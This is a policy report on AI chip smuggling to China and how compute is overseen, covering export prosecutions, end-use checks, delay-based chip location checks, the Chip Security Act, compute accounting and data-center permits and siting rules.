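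Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer was a company registered as a real-estate business. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, were exported between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators then stopped two more shipments, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The charges include export violations, smuggling and, for two defendants, money laundering.

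In the newest case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, on three counts on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled at more than $300 million, and an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold American AI technology to the Chinese government. The exports are among the oldest in these cases and date from 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026).

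Court results so far are mixed. EconoTimes reports 14 defendants across five federal cases, with several guilty pleas and judgments but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations against Liaw, Lui and others.

### An order that the sellers stopped

One prosecution concerns an order for servers that were never shipped. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* alleges that in October 2023, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The buyer certified that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million.

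The seller became suspicious during a compliance review in January 2024. The buyer had asked it to include two associates in correspondence, one of whom had a company in China, but nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't. The sale fell through, and so did a second order for 500 servers that the same man placed in the name of another Thai company.

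These checks worked because two firms had different information and each examined the buyer. The server maker knew who was writing the emails, and the chip manufacturer independently checked the buyer's story. The sale did not involve a license application because the declared destination was Thailand. The sellers acted because they could be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the servers were bound for China.

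A seller also has reasons not to scrutinize a large order too closely, since the order brings in revenue immediately and an investigation may never come. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that some of the people deceiving the compliance team worked for the company itself. Sellers' checks are still a useful early warning, but BIS can't count on a company to investigate its own senior executives.

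### Seizures in Malaysia and charges in Taiwan

Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful AI chips of US origin. On October 15, 2026, customs officers at the country's main airport found 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, that lacked the necessary permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. Officials did not name either country, and the investigation was still open.

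Malaysian customs had seized 72 servers at the same airport in June. They linked the October shipment to a group behind five attempted smuggling operations, including that one. The permit requirement gave officers grounds to hold goods in transit, which a US license requirement could not do by itself.

Taiwanese prosecutors have also acted. In August 2026, the Keelung prosecutors' office indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes. The servers contained B300s, which are much more powerful than the H200s that BIS is willing to consider for China. Taiwan had no specific offense for such exports as of June, so the charges probably rest on related offenses. A specific offense would let prosecutors charge exporters for the export itself.

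### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has a reliable count. The court cases provide a rough minimum, but they cover only the schemes that investigators found, and they give dollar values more often than numbers of chips.

Two known prices make a conversion possible. Hao Global's order with Lenovo works out at

$55.6 million ÷ 2,400 chips ≈ $23,200 per chip.

The Malaysian servers were worth about $407,000 each. If each held eight chips, they were worth about $51,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At these prices, the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case would contain between 10,000 and 22,000 chips.

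Adding the $300 million in the Los Angeles case and the $160 million in the Texas case brings the total to $970 million, or between 19,000 and 42,000 chips. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a similar total of about $974 million. But the $970 million includes only about three weeks of shipments in the Super Micro case. If all $2.5 billion worth of those servers went to China, the three cases would cover between 58,000 and 128,000 chips. Both ranges include some exports in the Texas case that failed.

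In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used indirect evidence to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, including through smuggling that had not been prosecuted. It concluded that the total was probably between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate depends on guessing how much smuggling goes undetected.

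The "hundreds of thousands" of chips that a source described to Reuters are separate from the smuggling estimates. Tolomia presents them as purchases by Chinese companies through their overseas subsidiaries, and many of those chips may still be in Malaysia or elsewhere outside China. Adding the figures together would confuse where a chip is with who controls it, and an overseer needs to know both.

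Smuggling 140,000 H100s could matter a great deal to a few Chinese developers without much changing the global distribution of computing power. That many chips would be enough for seven clusters the size of the one Amazon announced, but would make up less than 1% of the world's stock of AI chips in May 2026.

### Early refusals and late arrests

The dates in the five prosecutions show how long the authorities took.

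| Case | Last dated shipment to China | First arrest or public charges | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Hao Global) | May 2025, including attempts | May 2025 | Less than a month |
| Florida | January 2025 | November 2025 | About 10 months |
| Super Micro-linked | Mid-May 2025 | March 2026 | About 10 months |
| Los Angeles | 2024 | October 2026 | At least 21 months |
| Georgia (the Thai orders) | None | March 2026 | Not applicable |

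Investigators may have known about some shipments well before they made arrests, because gathering evidence takes time. But in ten months, a developer could train a model on smuggled servers and copy it elsewhere before prosecutors filed charges, and imprisoning the broker would not recover the servers or the model.

Court records overrepresent cases where controls failed, however. A seller that turns away a suspicious customer seldom announces it, and the Thai orders are public only because prosecutors later charged the buyers. The threat of 20 years in prison may also have deterred brokers who don't appear in the records. So the cases can't show what share of attempted diversions succeeded.

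The prosecutions show that enforcement mostly came late. Billions of dollars' worth of servers went to a single buyer before the authorities intervened, and at least half a billion dollars' worth allegedly reached China in about three weeks. The main reason seems to be that the declared buyers were in places where no license was needed, so BIS had no application to review. The prosecutions therefore show more about what happens without a license requirement than about how well licensing works.

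The November 2026 rule requires official approval before many of these shipments. If it had been in force earlier, the sellers would have needed permission for the servers going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. False answers might still have gone undetected, as they did at Super Micro, but BIS could have compared applications from different sellers and noticed an unknown company buying huge quantities. The rule does much less about purchases inside the United States. A shell company in Texas could still order 2,400 chips for delivery to an American warehouse, and the seller would not have to tell BIS.

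## Checking where servers are after delivery

An export license still applies after a server arrives, and the buyer may need permission to transfer the server to someone else. But by then the seller has been paid, and BIS can't take the server back. BIS can deny the buyer's next license, or cut off future chips, parts and repairs by putting the buyer on the Entity List. Those penalties worry a company that plans to keep buying, but they matter much less to a front company set up for a few large orders.

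*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical ways to oversee AI hardware, finds that export controls depend on verifying the end user after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries. The controls provide no means of doing either, and BIS has mostly had to send people to check in person.

### End-use checks

BIS calls these visits end-use checks, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes two kinds. In a pre-license check, BIS examines whether the foreign buyer is reliable and the deal is genuine before it decides on the license application. A post-shipment verification checks after delivery whether the buyer is using the goods as the license requires.

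Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, do much of this checking. They have no police powers abroad, so the host government has to allow the visit and the company has to let them in. The company therefore usually knows the date in advance. In October 2022 BIS set a policy that if a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporters take extra steps before shipping to it. After another 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List.

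At the site, an officer typically checks the machines against the shipping records, by model and serial number, and asks how the company uses the machines. A favorable result means that the goods the officer saw matched the paperwork on the day of the visit. In recent years BIS has completed on the order of a thousand checks a year across everything it controls, from machine tools to chips.

BIS has few people to check servers after delivery. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas. In the testimony *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, asked Congress to fund 65. Kessler also wanted to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. Mondaq puts the whole bureau's budget at $235 million in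 fiscal 2026, with $450 million requested for 2027.

Investigators inside the United States also have heavy caseloads. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Funding is only part of the problem. GAO found that the bureau had not done a full workforce-planning exercise since 2016, and that about 9% of its funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

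Penalties have grown much faster than staff. According to Kessler, BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. That is more than the bureau's 2026 budget, which helps the case for increasing the budget. But the big settlements in Kessler's testimony involved chipmaking equipment, design software and microelectronics, and fining a seller does not locate a missing server. Even 65 officials could visit any one data center only occasionally, and since November 2026 they have also had to monitor licensed AI servers in five more countries.

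### The 2,107 servers

The first of the two inspections in the Super Micro case, in August 2025, was the manufacturer's own audit. Its compliance staff wanted to confirm that the buyer in Southeast Asia still had the servers it had ordered, supposedly for its own use. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun, the broker, told Liaw the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Days later, Liaw was allegedly still placing new orders. If each server held eight chips, the auditors believed they had accounted for nearly 17,000 chips.

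Prosecutors allege that the units were nonworking replicas of servers already in China. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department made its own inspection that December. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish what the BIS officer concluded. Sun may clarify this, because his plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. Liaw denies the charges.

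More inspectors would not have fixed the August audit. According to the indictment, the compliance employee was elsewhere during the count, at the buyer's expense. The audit also seems to have tested only whether the right number of objects was present. An inspector who picked servers at random and asked to see them running would have learned far more from a much smaller number. Suppose only a tenth of the 2,107 had been fake. A random test of 50 would have missed every fake with a probability of about

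0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or one chance in 200. If they were all fake, one test would have been enough.

The warehouses should also have raised questions. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 2,107 H100 servers would draw about 21 megawatts, far more than an ordinary warehouse can supply. AI servers lose value quickly, so a company that had bought this many for its own use would want most of them running, though it might need to store some while it finished a data center.

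### Measuring distance by signal delay

A working chip can also provide evidence of its location over a network, without a visit. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted computer at a known address, say in Singapore, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back.
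3. The trusted computer checks the signature against its record for that chip and notes how long the reply took.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that

distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometers.

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of Singapore. The nearest part of China's Hainan province is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there or anywhere on the mainland.

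Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber. Someone with a private radio link could send signals faster than fiber allows, so a cautious regulator would assume the higher speed.

| Reply time | Farthest distance by fiber | Farthest distance at the speed of light | Conclusion for a computer in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Chip is in or near Singapore |
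| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Chip is not in mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Southern China is possible |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Most of China is possible |

An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. Kuala Lumpur is a little over 300 km from Singapore, so a chip there could in principle reply to a test from Singapore in just over 3 milliseconds. If the cable takes a route twice as long and the equipment adds another millisecond, the reply takes more than 7 milliseconds, which still rules out China. On a badly congested line it might take 40, which is too slow to rule out China. A regulator should treat a reply that slow as a reason to repeat the test or send an officer, not as proof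 that the chip has been moved, since honest operators have slow networks too.

Using more trusted computers narrows the area where the chip could be. If a second one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city by fiber, so it can't be in Singapore.

Location checks depend on knowing which chip is answering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts the key can answer for the chip from another place. The trusted computer must also report truthfully and be where the regulator thinks it is. Each chip needs its own key, and someone must record which keys went to which buyer. The server maker's serial numbers could supply much of that record.

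A location check also requires the chip to be switched on and connected. A smuggler can leave it offline, so a location rule needs a deadline for replies and a consequence for missing it. Under such a rule, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed immediately because they had no chips to sign a reply. Thousands of missing replies from one customer would have been hard to explain.

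However, a chip's proximity to Singapore doesn't show who owns it. A chip held by a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would pass the test, though US rules may bar the subsidiary from buying it.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has some of the technology for locating chips. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software that data-center operators can choose to install, and Reuters reported that the company had built a way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The location feature was to work first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Optional software can help honest operators prove that their chips are where they should be, but it does little to stop smugglers, who have no reason to install it.

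The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law.

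The bill lets Commerce choose the mechanism. The options include inspections of the buyer's site, statements by companies, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Requiring signed replies from every chip would give Commerce much stronger evidence than accepting company statements, because the replies don't depend on the buyer's honesty. Statements alone would offer little more than the false end-user documents in the Super Micro case.

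Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The Super Micro allegations support this objection. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and wants Commerce to act well before they expire. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. As worded, the requirement appears to leave out chips already installed abroad unless they move again, and it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

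Industry and its critics disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's existing software makes Foster's account plausible, at least for recent chips, but software for willing customers is easier to build than a check that has to withstand a hostile customer.

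As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, and Scott's support makes its passage more likely.

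Nvidia is expanding its own compliance work. It announced the expansion on November 30, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia also plans to appoint a compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes.

### Objections to on-chip checks

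Opponents worry that a chip-tracking mechanism would give attackers a new way in. Any added software can contain mistakes, and a flaw common to millions of chips could affect hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. The risk depends on what the mechanism can do. A location check only needs to sign a number, so it doesn't need access to the chip's memory or the power to switch the chip off. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's chips already support confidential computing, which protects code and data from outsiders while a program runs. Adding a signed reply to such a system is a smaller step than building a remote off switch. The signed reply would still need independent testing, because a badly designed update could expose more of the chip than its designers intended.

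Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. A country could then combine remote checks with visits, sending officers first to sites where a chip had stopped responding or its seal was broken.

Surveillance is a harder objection to answer. A delay measurement reveals only a rough area, perhaps hundreds of kilometers across, and no customer data. But a government that obtained regular replies from every chip would also have a list of who owns them, and it might later ask for more. Some proposals in Ansari's survey would make chips halt once they exceeded a computing limit. Engineers can't promise that a future government won't add such a feature. Congress could restrict what the mechanism may collect and do, but foreign customers would have to trust Congress to keep the restriction.

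That lack of trust could reduce sales. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays an NBC report on the dispute. Opponents of the bill, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, fear that it would hurt chip exports. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals, open new markets and increase sales. All three develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. Their argument is still reasonable for countries where American chips now need a license, because BIS could approve an order from an unfamiliar Malaysian buyer more readily if it could check on the chips afterward, but it is much weaker for buyers who can get a good enough chip from Huawei without any checks.

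Tracking chips is already a political issue in China. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. A compulsory location check would give the Chinese government a stronger reason to discourage purchases, which would push Chinese developers further toward hardware that the US government can't check.

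Some of these objections don't apply to human inspection. Scher and Thiergart think inspections are possible immediately. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The visits would require no new hardware and no new code on the chips. But they are more intrusive than a network reply, and a government has to let the inspectors in. Both approaches also depend on locating chips before any disappear, so Scher and Thiergart would start from self-reports and inspections or from monitoring at the fabrication plants.

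### Where a chip is and what it computes

American developers' chips are usually easy to locate, so domestic oversight depends more on knowing whether developers are using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Programs that classify workloads by power use, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against an operator who disguises a training run as something else.

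Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and an inspector verifies some of the entries, for example by rerunning part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust. The inspector then works out whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a general-purpose model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verify 90% of them, 1.44 million remain, far too few to reach the limit. But five such clusters would together have 7.2 million unverified hours, just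 enough to reach it if the operator could spread training across all five. To rule this out, inspectors would have to verify a larger share or add up the unverified hours across sites.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry the text of questions and answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the limit, but they wouldn't have to read the operator's code.

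Chips could also count their own operations. H100s already have counters for this, but the counters were built for debugging, and an operator who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them. One design that would be harder to tamper with puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each holding a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

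No working prototype of such a meter existed when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that schedule, a government that started in 2027 would reach widespread metering between 2032 and 2035.

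## Data-center siting: land, power and permits

Regulators can find out about a planned large data center without new hardware, because its developer has to apply for land, permits and electricity long before any chips arrive. Many of these applications are public. They show who is building, where, how big and roughly when, but they rarely identify the chips, tenants or models.

### What a developer has to file

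In the United States, a city or county must first allow a data center on the land under its zoning rules and approve the building plans. An environmental agency must permit equipment that pollutes the air, including the diesel generators that most data centers keep for power cuts. The local utility must agree to supply electricity, usually after studying whether its lines and power plants can meet the demand. Building on federal land requires a lease and usually a federal environmental review.

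| Application | Who decides | What the developer discloses | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Landowner, address, number and size of buildings | Tenants |
| Air permit | Environmental agency | Number and capacity of generators and gas turbines | How much power the computers will use |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Power needed and when, often in confidence | Type of chip |
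| Tax reduction | State or local government | Investment, jobs and deadlines | What the computers will do |
| Lease of public land | The agency that owns the land | Whatever the agency asks | Depends on the lease |

Air permits are especially useful for estimating a data center's size. Developers often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity approximates its peak power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking data centers warns that backup capacity is sometimes much smaller than that peak, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

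The name on an application may not reveal who owns or rents the data center. Developers often apply through subsidiaries with uninformative names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Meta, for example, planned its Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a company called Laidley LLC. Reporters usually identify the owner of such a large project eventually, but tenants are harder to identify because, according to Epoch AI, the rental arrangement for a particular data center is often secret.

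Local officials have little reason to ask which model will run in a data center, since a county planner doesn't need to know that to consider noise, traffic and water. A county that refused a permit because of the model would probably face a lawsuit, because its zoning powers concern the use of land.

### From megawatts to chips

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Suppose each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A 100-megawatt site can then hold

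100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips,

or about 70,000. That is three and a half times the cluster Amazon announced. At the training speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties, in about four days.

The 1.4-kilowatt figure is on the low side. A standard H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, which leaves only 10% for everything outside the server. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover networking and other computing equipment. It then multiplies by 1.2 at the big cloud companies, or by 1.4 elsewhere, to cover cooling and electrical losses. For an H100 at a big cloud company, this gives

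1.275 × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 1.74 kW.

Newer chips each need more power but perform much more computation with it. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts for 72 chips, and each chip has roughly 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

| Assumption for a 100 MW site | Power per chip | Chips | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 1.4 kW | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| H100 with Epoch AI's overheads | 1.74 kW | 57,000 | 57,000 |
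| GB200 rack with the same overheads | 2.28 kW | 44,000 | 100,000 |

With the same overheads, an official who wrongly assumed that the site held H100s would overestimate its number of chips by about 30% and underestimate its computing power by more than 40%.

Officials who rank the biggest data centers by electricity supply can also get the order of their computing power wrong. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, with 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, and estimates that its computing power equals that of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 20% less power but the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. Amazon's site uses the company's own chips, which provide less computing power per megawatt.

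Officials also need to know whether a megawatt figure covers a whole site or only its computing equipment, because the whole site typically needs 20% to 50% more power. Average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity, so a site can look smaller on its electricity bill than on its permit.

### Counting fans from space

Outside researchers already use permits and satellite images to track large sites. Epoch AI started with 13 American data centers, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI now covers 96 worldwide, with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

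The researchers look for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when a developer clears the land and puts on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show individual fans.

Because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw:

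computing equipment's power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

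The method can also fail badly. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 megawatts would therefore usually have between 71 and 140 megawatts, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about the type of chip.

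Experienced trackers can disagree too. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, so outsiders can't easily find out why the two rankings differ.

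On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracker covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missed. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs only 28 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a tracker that followed only the biggest sites could miss a serious AI developer.

A government could reduce these errors fairly cheaply by asking utilities for their largest customers' meter readings and sending someone to look at the cooling equipment. To learn who was renting the chips, it would still have to ask the operator.

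### Energy reporting, connection rules and moratoriums

The European Union has the broadest reporting rule. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report every year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those used only for defense or civil protection. The reports include each site's owner, operator, location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water consumption. At 1.275 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts can power fewer than 400 H100s, so the rule covers sites far too small for satellite researchers to find. The public sees only totals, because the figures for individual sites are confidential.

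EU officials designed this database to make data centers more efficient, and operators don't have to list their AI chips or tenants. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and energy they used in training, with an exemption for some open-source models. The EU's AI Office can request those documents. If the confidentiality rules allowed it, the office could compare a developer's figures with the database's records for the sites where the training took place. No regulator appears to have used the database this way.

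The United States has no comparable national register. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centers in a few areas in 2026. Utilities and state or local agencies still hold most of the information.

Texas requires developers to disclose more than most states do. A 2025 law covers new grid connections of at least 75 megawatts, enough for about 54,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Developers must tell the utility about their backup generators and about any similar request they have made in Texas that might lead them to drop this one. Disclosing similar requests helps the grid operator avoid planning for the same data center twice and would help an AI regulator avoid double-counting.

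Federal regulators have concentrated on data centers built beside power plants. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued an order for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Blank Rome's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* (2025) describes the order's aim as connecting these sites quickly, efficiently and fairly. PJM proposed detailed terms in February 2026. Under these terms, for example, electricity that a power plant sells to someone elsewhere doesn't count as "behind the meter," meaning supplied directly to the customer next door (Blank Rome, 2026). These definitions affect who pays for the grid, but not what a data center computes.

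Local opposition has led some governments to consider stopping construction. In 2026, New York legislators proposed a three-year pause on large data centers. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Supporters of such measures mostly cite electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. By contrast, a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of AI data centers until Congress enacted safeguards that included AI safety. It has not become law.

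A moratorium restricts American developers, but it applies equally to careful and reckless ones, and they can all keep using the chips they already have.

### Conditions on federal land

A government that owns the land can ask a tenant questions that a planning board can't. The Biden administration tried this in an executive order on January 14, 2025, which told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each for very large AI data centers. Developers would lease the land, pay for construction, provide enough clean electricity to match their needs and buy a share of their chips from American factories.

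Some of the conditions required developers to protect the facilities and model weights against theft and to take part in evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. These conditions applied to American companies and addressed what their models could do, so they were much closer to oversight than anything in a typical building permit.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, apparently before any developer had signed a lease under it. The replacement order speeds up environmental reviews and offers financial support. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with some related infrastructure and projects worth at least $500 million. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3 billion. The new order keeps federal land available but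 doesn't require tenants to evaluate their models or protect the weights.

The Energy Department later offered land at four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. As the landlord, it could still write similar conditions into the leases. Its leverage would depend on how much a developer wanted the site, because a company that disliked the terms could build on private land. The conditions would work best if the government offered something scarce in return, such as a quick connection to a large power supply.

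### Approved data centers abroad

The US government can decide whether a data center in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi gets American chips, even though it can't grant building permits there. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centers apply to become validated end users. Once BIS approved a site, suppliers could ship controlled chips to it without a separate license for each order.

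In exchange, the operator had to accept a detailed review. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask about the applicant's customers, security and compliance procedures, and that the host government would have to give assurances that the technology would be safe. Few siting authorities ask about a data center's customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have greatly expanded this system. It set licensing requirements worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and also covered exports of the weights of some advanced models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that baseline security duties for validated end users would start in January 2026.

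The rule divided validated end users into two types. A "universal" user, based in the United States or a close ally, could build in most of the world after a single approval. But it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia, about as many as fit in the 100-megawatt example. A "national" user needed approval for each country and faced a separate limit on chips in each one.

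To check those percentages, BIS would have needed to know how much computing power an American company had at home as well as abroad. The export-control rule would thus have given the government some of the domestic information it still lacks.

The Trump administration declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule after what Morrison Foerster describes as protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule's text remained in the regulations, and as late as August 2026 CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* showed standards for universal and national validated end users, covering physical, cyber and personnel security and respect for human rights. A November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says it had "never" enforced, and removed the export category for model weights.

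The Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence about whether worldwide siting limits would have worked. Its critics feared the limits would push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers, though those suppliers had few chips to spare.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual countries, particularly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Biden administration had set a precedent by supporting Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, the leading Emirati AI company, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says the security terms required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

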